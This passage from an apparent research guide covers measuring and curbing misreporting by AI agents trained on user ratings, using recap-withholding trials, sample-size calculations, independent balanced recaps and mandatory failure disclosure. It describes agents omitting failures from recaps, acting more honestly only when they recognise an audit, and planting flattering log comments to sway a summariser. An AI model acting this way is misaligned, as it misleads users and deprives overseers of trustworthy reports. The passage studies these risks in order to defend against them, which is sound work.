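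Suppose the copy trained with recaps has a gap of 25 points in ordinary use but returns to its original 10 points whenever it recognises an audit. If it recognises 60% of audits, its measured gap will be 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 points. If the other copy's gap is still 13, the estimated effect of the recap-dependent rating will be 3 points instead of 12. Recognition may also improve during training, so later checkpoints could seem more honest than earlier ones even though their ordinary recaps had become more selective.

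Reading the model's reasoning can reveal some but not all of these cases. In targeted tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

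Paired logs and direct questions are probably the easiest tests for the model to detect, since an owner rarely asks about one invoice straight after receiving a recap. The auditor should use real logs with ordinary faults, send the usual recap request, and ask any questions only after saving the recap. Measuring the disclosure gap in recaps that real users have already received also helps, because the audit adds nothing to the prompt that the model could detect. Those recaps describe different work at each stage of training, so they can't replace the fixed logs. But if the gap is much larger in real recaps than in the test, even after adjusting for the importance of the events, the auditor shouldn't trust a reassuring test result.

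## Randomly withholding recaps to measure their effect on ratings

Selective recaps distort training only if they change ratings. A developer can test whether they do by withholding the recap from randomly chosen users and comparing their ratings with those of users who read one. An audit can't show this, because it measures what the agent wrote and not how users responded. Nobody appears to have published such a randomized trial for delayed ratings of an AI agent's work. The closest evidence comes from medicine, marketing and a diary chatbot.

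### Setting up the trial

Before the agent writes its recap, the rating software assigns each user at random to one of three groups:

- Agent's recap: the user reads the agent's recap and then rates the work.
- No recap: the user rates the work without reading a recap.
- Independent recap: the user reads a recap by a person or system that gains nothing from the rating, and then rates the work. ("Replacing the agent's recap with an independent, balanced one" covers how to write it.)

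The agent should write a recap for every user, including those who won't be shown it, without knowing which users will see it. Otherwise it could do the task or write the recap differently for users whose ratings depend on the recap. Assigning users to groups before the recaps are written also prevents anyone from deciding who sees a recap based on how flattering it is.

All three groups answer the same question on the same scale, the same number of days after the work. They should also get the same notice that a rating is coming. *Mere Measurement "Plus"* (Bone, Lemon and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which customers who expected to evaluate a service gave more weight to what went wrong.

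The developer then compares the groups as the software assigned them, so a user who never opened the recap still counts in the recap group. Dropping such users would bias the comparison, because people who ignore recaps may be busier or more contented than average. The developer can't tell which people in the no-recap group would have ignored one, so it can't drop them too.

### Recap lift on bad and good months

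The recap lift is the average rating with the agent's recap minus the average rating without it. An honest recap can also raise ratings, so the developer needs to compare the lift in bad months with the lift in good months.

We can compare the invoicing month, which had 30 successes and 10 failures, with a better month that had 38 successes and 2 failures, where the owner knows about both failures. Suppose the owner rates by the same rule as before and, as in one of the earlier cases, remembers every known failure but only half of the successes. Without a recap, the owner gives the bad month 7.1 and the good month 9.0.

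| Recap | Lift, bad month | Lift, good month | Average lift | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.40 | −0.1 |
| 12 successes, no failures | +0.63 | +0.21 | +0.42 | +0.4 |

Both recaps raise ratings by almost the same amount on average. But the selective recap raises the bad month's rating three times as much as the good month's, while the complete recap raises the two by similar amounts.

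This matters because training rewards better work through the difference in ratings between good and bad months. The good month scores 2.0 points more than the bad one with complete recaps, but only 1.5 points more with selective recaps. The developer should therefore report the lift on failed work separately, and how much it differs from the lift on successful work. The developer should use the event list to determine which months count as bad, since the recap may have changed the owner's opinion.

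Even the increase in ratings for failed work needs a benchmark, because in this example a complete recap also raises the bad month's rating. The independent recap provides one. If the independent recap is complete, the owner rates the bad month 0.3 points lower after reading it than after reading the agent's selective recap. Both ratings follow a recap, so the difference comes from what the agent's recap contains or leaves out.

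### Prompts and what people report

Medical researchers have long known that how they ask about the past changes the answers. In a drug trial, staff can ask an open question, such as how the patient has been feeling, or go through a checklist of possible symptoms. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking. Most compared open questions with checklists or rating scales.

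Checklists produced more reports than open questions. Where the reviewers could calculate a comparable figure, the share of people reporting at least one problem after an open question was 12% to 64% of the share on a checklist.

Only five of the studies randomly assigned people to a method. In 25, the same people answered both ways, which may exaggerate the difference because the second question gives them another chance to remember. Allen and colleagues judged the studies low in quality and too varied to combine into one estimate. But the difference was consistently in the same direction, which suggests that users without a recap will overlook many of the failures they once knew about.

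Users who get no recap may be most likely to overlook minor problems. In six studies, people tended to mention the more severe or bothersome problems when asked an open question, and to mention some milder ones only when asked about them specifically. Other studies found no such pattern, and in two, some quite severe problems came up only in an interview. A developer therefore can't assume that a user without a recap will remember everything important.

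Prompting doesn't produce a complete record either. *How experiences become data* describes antimalarial and antiretroviral drug trials in which some problems emerged only in long interviews after the checklist. Prompts can also produce false reports. In *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, a study of hospital patients, reviewers accepted 540 of 613 reports prompted by questions about four areas of care, but only 5 of 54 prompted by a single question about a visit after discharge. They rejected the other 49 because they found too little evidence or attributed the problem to the underlying disease.

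A selective recap reminds people of successes, unlike a checklist of possible problems. Bone and colleagues tested something closer to a selective recap with customers of an American chain of portrait studios. Of the customers who phoned the chain's feedback line, 7,260 heard a survey that began by asking what had gone well on their visit, and the other 14,468 heard the same survey without that question. Over the next year, the first group spent an average of $143.16 each, about 8% more than the second group's $132.25.

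The researchers think that describing good memories made them easier to recall later. A recap of successes could have a similar effect, though reading somebody else's list may do less than writing one's own. The experiment also measured spending, so it doesn't show how much a rating would change. *Want to Increase Sales* (Bettencourt, 2017) warns managers to watch for changes in when and how a company asks its questions, which may be attempts to manipulate feedback scores. The same caution applies to a developer who lets the agent decide what users read before rating it.

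### MemUse and unprompted reminders

An AI system can also remind users of past events in ordinary conversation. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied this in *MemUse* with "Luke", a diary chatbot built on GPT-4.1-mini. Forty people talked to Luke over four months and rated each of their 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven memory conditions. In one, Luke had only a summary of earlier conversations. In the other six, it had the same summary plus past messages.

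The extra memory made Luke much better at answering factual questions about earlier conversations, with accuracy ranging from 19.7% to 70.1%, but it didn't make users more satisfied. After the researchers removed 11 people, most of whom gave nearly the same rating every time, each condition's average differed from the summary-only average by less than 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings.

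Luke brought up a past event unprompted in 66 confirmed cases. Most of these reminders were accurate, but accuracy had almost no relationship with satisfaction (a rank correlation of −0.05). Timing seemed to matter more. In the eight rated sessions where a language-model judge labeled the reminder badly timed, satisfaction averaged 0.48 standard deviations below the user's norm. Users continued the topic Luke had raised in only 19 of 64 cases.

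These findings about reminders are correlational. The researchers randomised how much Luke could remember, but not whether it brought up the past in a particular session. In one session, Luke asked how the day had gone for the user's "little superhero", and the user replied that they had just had a serious fight with their wife. A low rating after such a day might have nothing to do with Luke's question. Eight badly timed reminders are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

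We can't estimate the size of any recap lift from MemUse because it had no group without a recap. Every condition included a summary, and users could read summaries of past conversations before each session. The ratings also covered a conversation that had just ended, not work whose results took weeks to appear. The study suggests that reminding people of the past doesn't necessarily please them, so a developer shouldn't assume that the lift is positive.

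### How many ratings the trial needs

Suppose ratings on the ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the developer wants to detect a lift of 0.3 points. The usual targets are a 5% chance of reporting a lift when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a lift of that size if it exists (the power). The number of ratings in each group is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

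where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the lift, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. This gives 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.09, or about 700 ratings per group. All three groups together need about 2,100.

If half the work failed, detecting a difference of 0.3 between the lifts on failed and successful work takes four times as many ratings as detecting an overall lift of 0.3. Each lift is estimated from half the ratings, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one lift from the other doubles the variance again.

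| What the trial has to detect | Share of work that failed | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| An average lift of 0.3 | Any | 700 |
| A difference of 0.3 between the lifts | 50% | 2,800 |
| A difference of 0.3 between the lifts | 20% | 4,400 |
| A difference of 0.42 between the lifts | 50% | 1,400 |

In general, the developer divides 700 by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of work that failed. Failures should be uncommon in a good agent's work, so the most informative comparison also needs the largest sample. The last row uses the difference from the selective recap in the earlier example. If the owner had remembered successes and failures equally well, that difference would have been about 0.3.

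Adjusting for ratings that users gave before the trial can reduce the number of ratings needed. If the earlier ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the trial ratings, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, and 450 ratings per group are enough to detect an average lift of 0.3. But several ratings from one user provide less information than the same number from different users. If each user gives five monthly ratings with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the developer needs about 1,540 ratings per group without the adjustment, from roughly 310 users.

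Finding no significant lift in a small trial is weak evidence that recaps don't raise ratings. With 100 ratings per group, the 95% interval around the measured lift extends about 0.55 points in each direction, so a measured lift of zero is still consistent with a true lift of half a point.

### Assigning users or single tasks

If users rate each job separately, the developer can randomly show recaps for some of a user's jobs and withhold them for others. Comparing ratings from the same user removes differences between generous and strict raters. If ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, 490 users who each rate one job with a recap and one without would be enough to detect a 0.3 increase in the average rating. Randomizing by user instead would take 1,400 users giving one rating each.

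The saving depends on a recap affecting only the rating of the job it describes. A glowing recap of one invoice may improve the owner's opinion of the assistant and so raise the ratings of jobs without a recap. If a recap adds 0.3 points to its own job and 0.1 to the user's other jobs, the measured effect is only 0.2 points. An owner who gets recaps for some jobs may also wonder why the others have none.

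Switching a user between recaps and no recaps from month to month has the same problem, and the effects of a recap may take a long time to fade. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* reports a field experiment in financial services in which measuring customers' satisfaction changed what they bought and how likely they were to leave. The effects grew for months and were still present a year later. Nobody knows whether the effects of recaps last as long, but a gap of a few weeks between conditions may be too short.

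It is safer to randomize by user and keep each user in the same group throughout the trial. Users who share an account or work for the same firm should go in the same group, since they may forward recaps to one another. New users are especially useful because they haven't read any of the agent's recaps. For users who have, the trial measures the effect of one more recap, which may be smaller than the effect of receiving recaps regularly.

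The developer should analyse each user's first rating separately from the later ones. If recaps raise ratings by 0.2 in the first month and 0.6 in the sixth, they may have gradually inflated users' impressions of the agent. If the effect shrinks over time, users may have learned to discount what the agent tells them.

### Users who look up the history themselves

Some people in the no-recap group will check their inbox, open the agent's activity page, or ask the agent what it did that month, and the agent's answer is itself a recap. If 30% of the group gets the same information in these ways, a true lift of 0.3 will look like 0.21, and the trial will need about 1,400 ratings per group instead of 700.

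Removing these users from the analysis would make matters worse. People who look things up are probably more likely to suspect a problem, so the remaining no-recap users would be unusually satisfied. The developer should keep everyone in their assigned group and record what each user looked up.

The records can also be used to estimate the effect of reading a recap. Suppose 80% of the recap group and 30% of the no-recap group read the agent's account, and the recap group's average rating is 0.15 higher. Dividing 0.15 by the 50-point difference in reading gives a lift of 0.3 among users who read a recap only because the trial gave them one. This calculation assumes that the assignment affects ratings only through reading, which would be false if, for example, users in the no-recap group gave lower ratings because they were annoyed at not getting a recap.

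The developer could reduce the problem by turning off the agent's own summaries while the rating form is open. Blocking access to the records would be unreasonable, since they belong to the user. The trial also doesn't need to stop users from looking through bank statements and emails, because that is part of how people ordinarily judge work.

### Recaps that change who answers

Many users won't submit a rating, and a recap can influence which ones do. Suppose half the users had a good month and would rate it 9, and the other half had a bad month and would rate it 5, whether or not they read a recap.

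| Group | Good-month users who answer | Bad-month users who answer | All users who answer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 40% | 40% | 40% | 7.0 |
| Agent's recap | 50% | 30% | 40% | 7.5 |

The trial shows a half-point lift in the average rating even though nobody changed their rating. Both groups have the same overall response rate, so comparing response rates wouldn't reveal the problem.

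Errors from non-response can be large enough to reverse a result. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2016) analysed data from a direct-marketing firm that regularly surveyed its customers. Without correcting for which customers the firm chose to survey and which of them replied, they estimated that completing a survey increased purchases by 15%. After correcting for both, they estimated that it reduced purchases by more than 17%.

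A second experiment by Bone and colleagues illustrates both an unsafe comparison and a safer one. A software company emailed a survey to people who had downloaded a free trial of its product. Of the 8,384 customers in the analysis, only 186 completed it. Those who completed the ordinary version then spent $6.66 on average, compared with $1.27 among those who ignored the invitation. The researchers attribute this difference to taking the survey, but people who already intended to buy may have been more willing to take it.

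The comparison between the survey's two versions is more reliable, because customers clicked the link before they could see which version they would get, and only three people dropped out afterwards. Customers who began by describing what they had liked spent $8.85 on average, compared with $6.66 for those who got the ordinary version. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because each group had fewer than 100 people.

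A recap trial can send every group the same invitation and show any recap only after the user opens the rating form. The recap then can't affect who opens the form, although it can still affect who finishes it.

The event list provides a further check because it covers users who never answered. In the example, bad months make up half of the ratings in the no-recap group but only 37.5% in the recap group. Weighting the bad-month ratings to count for half in both groups brings both averages back to 7.0. This correction works only if the users who answered resemble those who had similar months but didn't answer, and the angriest owners may have stopped using the agent. The developer should therefore phone a random sample of the people who didn't answer and ask them the same question.

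### What ratings without a recap can't show

Ratings in the no-recap group come from memory and whatever the user happened to see, so they don't measure the true quality of the work. In the original invoicing example, the owner gave 8.3 without a recap but 7.5 with complete information. A recap that left out only the failures the owner never saw didn't raise the rating above 8.3, even though it was selective.

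People also tend to judge a long period by its end. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, used surveys and experiments to study how voters judge American presidents. They found that voters wanted to consider economic growth over the whole term, but relied on growth in the election year because the full-term figure wasn't readily available. When the researchers gave them that figure, voters no longer put extra weight on the final year.

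Business owners differ from voters, but an owner without a recap might similarly give too much weight to the last week. Training on those ratings would favour an assistant that does its best work just before the rating. Healy and Lenz's result also supports complete recaps, since accurate information brought people's judgments closer to the standard they had meant to use.

Withholding the recap also doesn't stop an agent from gaining by hiding failures earlier. If the assistant notices an undercharge on the 12th, it can tell the owner that day or say nothing. Keeping quiet about all four undercharges would raise the rating from 7.5 to 8.3 even if nobody read a recap. To find this behaviour, an auditor has to compare the event list with the messages the agent sent while working.

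The recap lift also doesn't show what in the recap raised the rating. Omissions, false claims, a cheerful tone or a tidy layout could all contribute. The disclosure gap and the count of false claims help separate these causes. For example, if the lift on failed work is large only when the recap omits a severe failure, omission is a likely cause. But the trial didn't randomise what the agent omitted, so months with omissions may differ from the others in other ways.

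### The cost to users and the option of a later recap

Withholding a recap can hurt the people in the trial. A user who received it might have sent a corrected invoice, warned a customer or stopped relying on the assistant. Measuring ratings doesn't justify hiding a leaked card number for a month. Every group should immediately be told about severe events and anything the user needs to act on. The trial should then measure how adding a recap to those notices affects ratings.

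A developer can also withhold the recap from fewer users. With two equal groups, detecting an average lift of 0.3 takes 1,400 ratings, half of them from users without a recap. If only a fifth of users go without, the trial needs about 2,200 ratings, but only 440 from users without a recap. Going below a fifth does little to reduce that second number. At a tenth, it is still 390, while the total rises to about 3,900.

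For most work, the best option is to send the recap immediately after the user submits the rating. The recap then can't influence that rating, and the user waits only a few minutes longer for the information. The recap should be complete, because the owner needs to learn about the four undercharged invoices as well as the successes. The owner will remember this recap when giving the next month's rating, so the first rating is the safest comparison.

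The developer could also let users revise their rating after reading the recap, as long as the original stays on record. An experiment on product summaries suggests that using the change in rating to measure the recap lift, instead of comparing separate groups, could give the wrong answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI-generated summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. Half the designs put the summary first and half put the reviews first, and participants gave their opinion after each step.

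 The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Once a user has given a rating, a recap may change their opinion less than it would have changed their first judgment. The revision would then understate the recap lift. Asking users whether the recap swayed them isn't a reliable alternative, because participants in the experiment consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their judgments more. Negative summaries also changed opinions more than positive ones. If recaps of past work have the same effect, leaving out a failure could help a rating more than adding a success.

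The agent's recaps will change as training continues, so the results of a trial on an early version may not hold for a later one. A developer who continues training on ratings should keep a small, randomly chosen group of users who get their recaps only after rating, and should regularly choose new members so that the same users don't always wait.

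## Replacing the agent's recap with an independent, balanced one

Users who rate without a recap are poorly informed, so someone other than the agent has to tell them what happened. A writer with no stake in the rating has no reason to flatter the agent but can still write a slanted recap. The developer therefore has to check both that the writer is independent and that the recap is balanced.

### Producing the recap

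The writer works from the finished event list (see "Building a record of failures from the logs") and uses the log to look up details. Like the auditor who compiles that list, the writer shouldn't see the agent's own recap. The developer should set the new recap's length and layout before the month begins. Otherwise, someone could hide failures by asking for a shorter recap after a bad month.

The writer must also gain nothing from a high rating. A support worker whose bonus depends on customer satisfaction has a reason to describe the agent's work too favorably. If the writer is a model, the developer shouldn't train it on the ratings or on whether users liked its recaps. A copy that shares the agent's parameters is also unsuitable, because each training update changes the copy too, so its recaps could become more selective even if nobody scores them.

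Before any user reads a recap, the developer should test the writer on copies of old records with planted failures. Adding the failures to the event list tests only the writing, while adding them to the log also tests the extraction of events. A writer that reports all 20 planted severe failures could still miss almost 14% of such failures in general (the upper 95% confidence limit). To bring that limit below 5%, the writer would have to report about 60 planted failures without a miss. The test should also include successes of similar importance, because otherwise a writer that reports every failure and almost no successes would pass.

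*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for finding misbehaviour in agents' logs and includes a prompt that would suit describing single events. The prompt gives a language model one action and the environment's response, and the model must describe a failed action as failed, with wording such as "Attempted to". The model must also suggest the agent's likely motive, but a recap writer should leave this out because a generous guess can excuse a failure.

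### What counts as balance

A balanced recap mentions successes and failures in proportion to their number and importance. This means the disclosure gap is zero at each level of importance. The table shows three recaps of the invoicing month, which had 30 successes and 10 failures. The last column gives the rating from a user who judges only by the share of successes in the recap.

| Recap | Successes mentioned | Failures mentioned | Disclosure gap | Rating |
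|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 12 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 0 points | 7.5 |
| Equal numbers | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 | −67 points | 5.0 |
| Selective | 12 of 30 | 0 of 10 | +40 points | 10.0 |

The recap with equal numbers of successes and failures is false balance. It would harm training because it makes good and bad months look alike. A month with 38 successes and 2 failures would also get 5.0 if the recap mentioned two of each, so the agent would gain nothing by doing better work.

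However, the owner needs to know about all ten failures to fix them. The simplest solution is to begin every recap with the totals ("30 of 40 invoices were correct") and then describe a proportional selection of events. The owner can get the full list of failures straight after rating.

When a recap can't include every event, the writer should prefer, among events of similar importance, those the user is least likely to know about, whether they are successes or failures. Suppose the recap includes 12 successes but has room for only four of the ten failures, and the owner, as before, remembers half of the jobs they know about that the recap omits. The owner then has 21 successes in mind. If the writer picks the four failures at random, the owner has about 5.8 failures in mind on average and gives a rating of roughly 7.8. If the writer picks the four undercharged invoices that the owner never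 saw, the owner has 7 failures in mind and gives the correct rating, 7.5.

Weighting by importance can change the proportions. Suppose the month's events are as follows, where a "severe" success is one on which a great deal depended:

| Importance | Successes | Failures | Share mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | 3 | All |
| Moderate | 12 | 3 | One third |
| Minor | 15 | 4 | None |

This recap has no disclosure gap at any level, but it mentions 7 successes and 4 failures, so a user who counted them would give 6.4. That may be fairer than 7.5, depending on how events are weighted by severity. If severe, moderate and minor events have weights of 10, 3 and 1, the weighted share of successes gives a rating of 6.5. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it gives 7.2. The choice of weights is a judgment, so the developer should agree on them with users in advance. Severe failures belong in every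 recap regardless of the weights.

A recap with the right proportions can still favour the agent through its order and level of detail. Putting all the successes first could influence the rating. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI summaries had more influence when people read them first. The writer can avoid this by sorting events by importance, then by date, regardless of whether they went well.

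To describe events in equal detail, a recap should include the same fields for each one, such as what the user requested, what happened, what it cost or saved, and what remains to be done. If a recap uses 25 words for each of 12 successes and 5 words for each of 4 failures, the failures make up a quarter of the events but only about 6% of the text.

### Independence doesn't ensure balance

Language models often change the tone of a text when they summarise it, even when they have no stake in how readers react. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, the label changed in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary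 resembled the beginning of the text noticeably more than the middle. A recap with the same bias could give too much attention to the first week of the month.

The changes didn't consistently make the text more positive. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with customers' star ratings for 500 reviews, the two agreed 92% of the time.

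In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. The study describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment shows that a distorted summary can strongly influence a decision, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary summary would.

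Telling a model to be unbiased may not help. The earlier version of the study tested 18 remedies, and none fixed every problem. When a prompt described Llama-3-8B-Instruct as an unbiased summariser, the share of review summaries that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, and changes in tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. Requiring equal space for the beginning, middle and end improved overall coverage, but the share favouring the beginning still rose to 15.1%.

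An accurate summary can also change a reader's decision by leaving out qualifications. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies. Models shortened each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models then classified either the original or the summary as supporting a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. Because a model can give different answers when it reads the same document twice, the study also measured how often that happened.

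| What the deciding model read | Changed decisions, filings | Changed decisions, calls | Cost for all filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% | – |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 |
| The better of two summaries, chosen by checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

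Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the ordinary summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed the decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of other facts. The invoicing equivalent would be a recap that correctly reports 40 invoices sent but omits that some used last year's hourly rate.

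Asking the writer to keep caveats is probably the remedy with the most benefit for the effort. Choosing between two summaries did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the best method, decisions changed almost three times as often as when the model reread the original. Models made these decisions, so the percentages may not apply to people.

A slant can also be obvious to readers when it barely shows in the counts. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025), two models summarised 200 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model summarised each ruling four times, once with no assigned role, once as a judge and once as each of the two opposing sides, which produced 1,600 summaries. Other models listed the facts and legal reasoning in each ruling, marked which points favoured one side, and checked which points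 each summary included. The score, which works like a disclosure gap, is the share of favourable points included minus the share of unfavourable ones. The table gives the average scores for the criminal cases, from the defence's point of view, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

| Assigned role | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | +1.2 points | −2.5 points |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 points | −9.3 points |
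| Judge, told to be impartial | +2.6 points | −7.1 points |
| No role | +4.7 points | −4.4 points |

The summaries written without an assigned role weren't neutral, and neither were those written in the role of an impartial judge. But the imbalance scores are small, and many are no larger than their variation across combinations of models. Some of the imbalance in legal reasoning may also be reasonable, because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and a good summary should include the arguments that decided the case.

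Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer slant in a sample of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all of the defence-attorney summaries by o1, one of the two models, favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. A slant was likely because the defence prompt asked for supporting arguments, but surprisingly little of it appeared in the share of facts included. A developer should therefore also ask people who don't know who wrote a recap whether it makes the month look better or worse than the event list does.

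### Choosing the writer

| Writer | Likely cost | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Setup work, then almost nothing | Can't explain unusual events; repeats any mistake in the event list |
| Different model | A few cents per recap | Drops caveats; has a slant of its own |
| Frozen copy of the agent's model | A few cents per recap | Keeps any omissions learned before training on ratings; may overlook what the agent overlooked |
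| Person | About $10 per recap | Gets tired and applies the rules inconsistently |
| Two writers arguing opposite cases | At least twice the cost of one, plus the user's time | Can make good and bad months look alike |

The model costs assume prices like those in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where summarising a filing cost 2 to 3 cents. The cost for a person assumes 20 minutes' work at $30 an hour. For 10,000 users, hiring people would cost $100,000 a month, while using a model would cost a few hundred dollars. The people hired would also have to read users' private records.

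The easiest way to keep a recap balanced is to generate it from a template. The template can report the totals, list every severe event, and fill the remaining space with events drawn at random from each level of importance. But it can't explain why something happened, such as that a customer received two versions of an invoice because the timesheet changed after the first one went out.

A different model can add such explanations. Its slant may be hard to predict, since Lee and colleagues found that, on average, summaries by two of their four models led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. But the developer can measure the slant and choose another model if the slant is too large.

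A frozen copy of the agent's model, saved before training on ratings began, can't have learned anything from them. But it would keep any disclosure gap that already existed, such as the 10-point gap in the earlier example of matched copies.

Two writers arguing opposite cases may each find events that the other ignores. But if both get equal space, the user sees as much criticism after a good month as after a bad one. Their slants also may not cancel out. In Cho and colleagues' criminal cases, the legal reasoning scores for summaries written as the defence attorney and as the prosecutor average −5.9 points, no closer to zero than the −4.4 for summaries written with no role. Opposing writers are more useful for finding missing events before someone else writes the recap.

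For most developers, the best choice is probably a template for the totals and severe events, with short explanations from a different model. People can check a sample of the recaps. The CTXGAP study tested another option, which is to have a second model rewrite the agent's own recap (see "Requiring the agent to disclose its failures").

### Users who trust an incomplete recap

An independent recap can only include failures that are in the event list. If an undercharged invoice is missing from the list, the recap may also make the owner less likely to notice the undercharge elsewhere, such as in a bank statement. Nobody seems to have tested this with people reading recaps, but an experiment with language models shows how strong such an effect could be.

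In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. In 48 of the answers, a newer standard had replaced the cited one. The models could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions, they also got a line about the cited document from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

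| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Record worded "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the cases they missed, they approved the answer without raising any problem. Changing the wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help them catch the problems they had caught with no record. With an explicit warning, three of the models caught nearly all of those problems again.

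The warning also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete record and no warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8 and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as when they had only the texts. The models seem to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

If people react similarly, a line such as "no other faults recorded" would do little to keep the owner alert, and a general warning might make the owner doubt correct invoices. A more specific statement may work better, such as "the software recalculated 15 of the 40 invoices, and nobody checked the other 25." The developer could test this by planting a fault in an example month and measuring how often people find it with each wording.

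### The agent can still write for the summariser

The agent can influence an independent recap if the model writing it reads the agent's comments. Suppose the agent undercharges a bakery by $200 and notes in the log that there was "a small rounding difference, now resolved". The recap model may repeat the note or leave the event out, and the owner gives a higher rating. Training then makes such notes more likely, even if the agent doesn't know that another model writes the recap.

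Agents can leave these comments in file names, descriptions of changes, labels for their tool calls, and notes to themselves. When an agent runs out of room for its history, it often summarises its work, discards most of the earlier record, and continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies how such summaries can misstate what the agent has permission to do, and cites a report of summaries that contained instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. A recap writer that treated these notes as part of the log would still be reading the agent's own account.

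To measure how the agent's comments influence the recap, the developer can give the writer two versions of the same log that differ only in those comments. If the writer mentions 80% of failures when the comments are neutral and 55% when they are flattering, flattering comments can keep a quarter of all failures out of the recap.

The remedy is to give the recap's writer only events that software recorded. For an invoice, these would include the hours in the timesheet, the amount on the invoice, the mail server's response and any later correction. Whoever compiles the event list also has to use only these records, or the agent's comments will influence the recap through the list. The agent can still affect the records through its actions, for instance by turning off error messages, but it can no longer supply its own interpretation.

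With this restriction, the writer can no longer explain why the agent chose one supplier over another, or report that it tried three times to reach a customer by a route the software didn't record. Some failures also appear only in the agent's comments. For example, if a timesheet is missing and the agent notes that it guessed 12 hours, the software may record an ordinary invoice for 12 hours.

Some of the agent's work is text, such as an email to a customer, and the recap writer has to read it to judge it. The agent may make an excuse in the email, for example by calling an undercharge a courtesy discount. The recap writer should check any such claim against the owner's instructions before repeating it.

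One compromise is to let comments add failures to the recap but never remove or soften them, so the missing timesheet would appear. But the agent would get lower ratings in the months when it wrote honest notes, so training could teach it to stop writing them. Sending the comments to an auditor is safer. The auditor uses them to look for missed failures but withholds the findings until the user has rated the work, so an honest note can't lower that month's rating through the recap.

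## Requiring the agent to disclose its failures

An independent writer who works from software records can't report failures that appear only in the agent's own notes, such as a guess at missing hours. The developer can require the agent to disclose these failures itself, but a general request for openness isn't enough. Smyth and colleagues asked agents in OverclaimBench to explain how they had scoped their reviews, yet most of the agents that left files unread still misled the reader.

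### A rule that an auditor can check

The rule has to specify which events the agent must report, where they go, what evidence they need, and what the agent writes if it found no failures. For the invoicing assistant, it could require the following:

- The recap opens with the number of jobs that succeeded, failed and remain unchecked.
- A section on failures and open risks comes next, before any description of successes.
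- Every severe or moderate failure gets its own entry. Minor failures can share one entry that gives their number.
- Failures from early in the month appear even if the agent reported them at the time.
- If the agent found no failures, it states this, names the checks it ran and lists the jobs it didn't check.

The opening totals keep a long list of failures from making a good month look bad. Each entry should have the same fields, so that the auditor can compare the entries with the log one by one.

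| Field | Acceptable | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Invoice 17, to the bakery | An invoice |
| What went wrong | Used last year's hourly rate | A billing issue |
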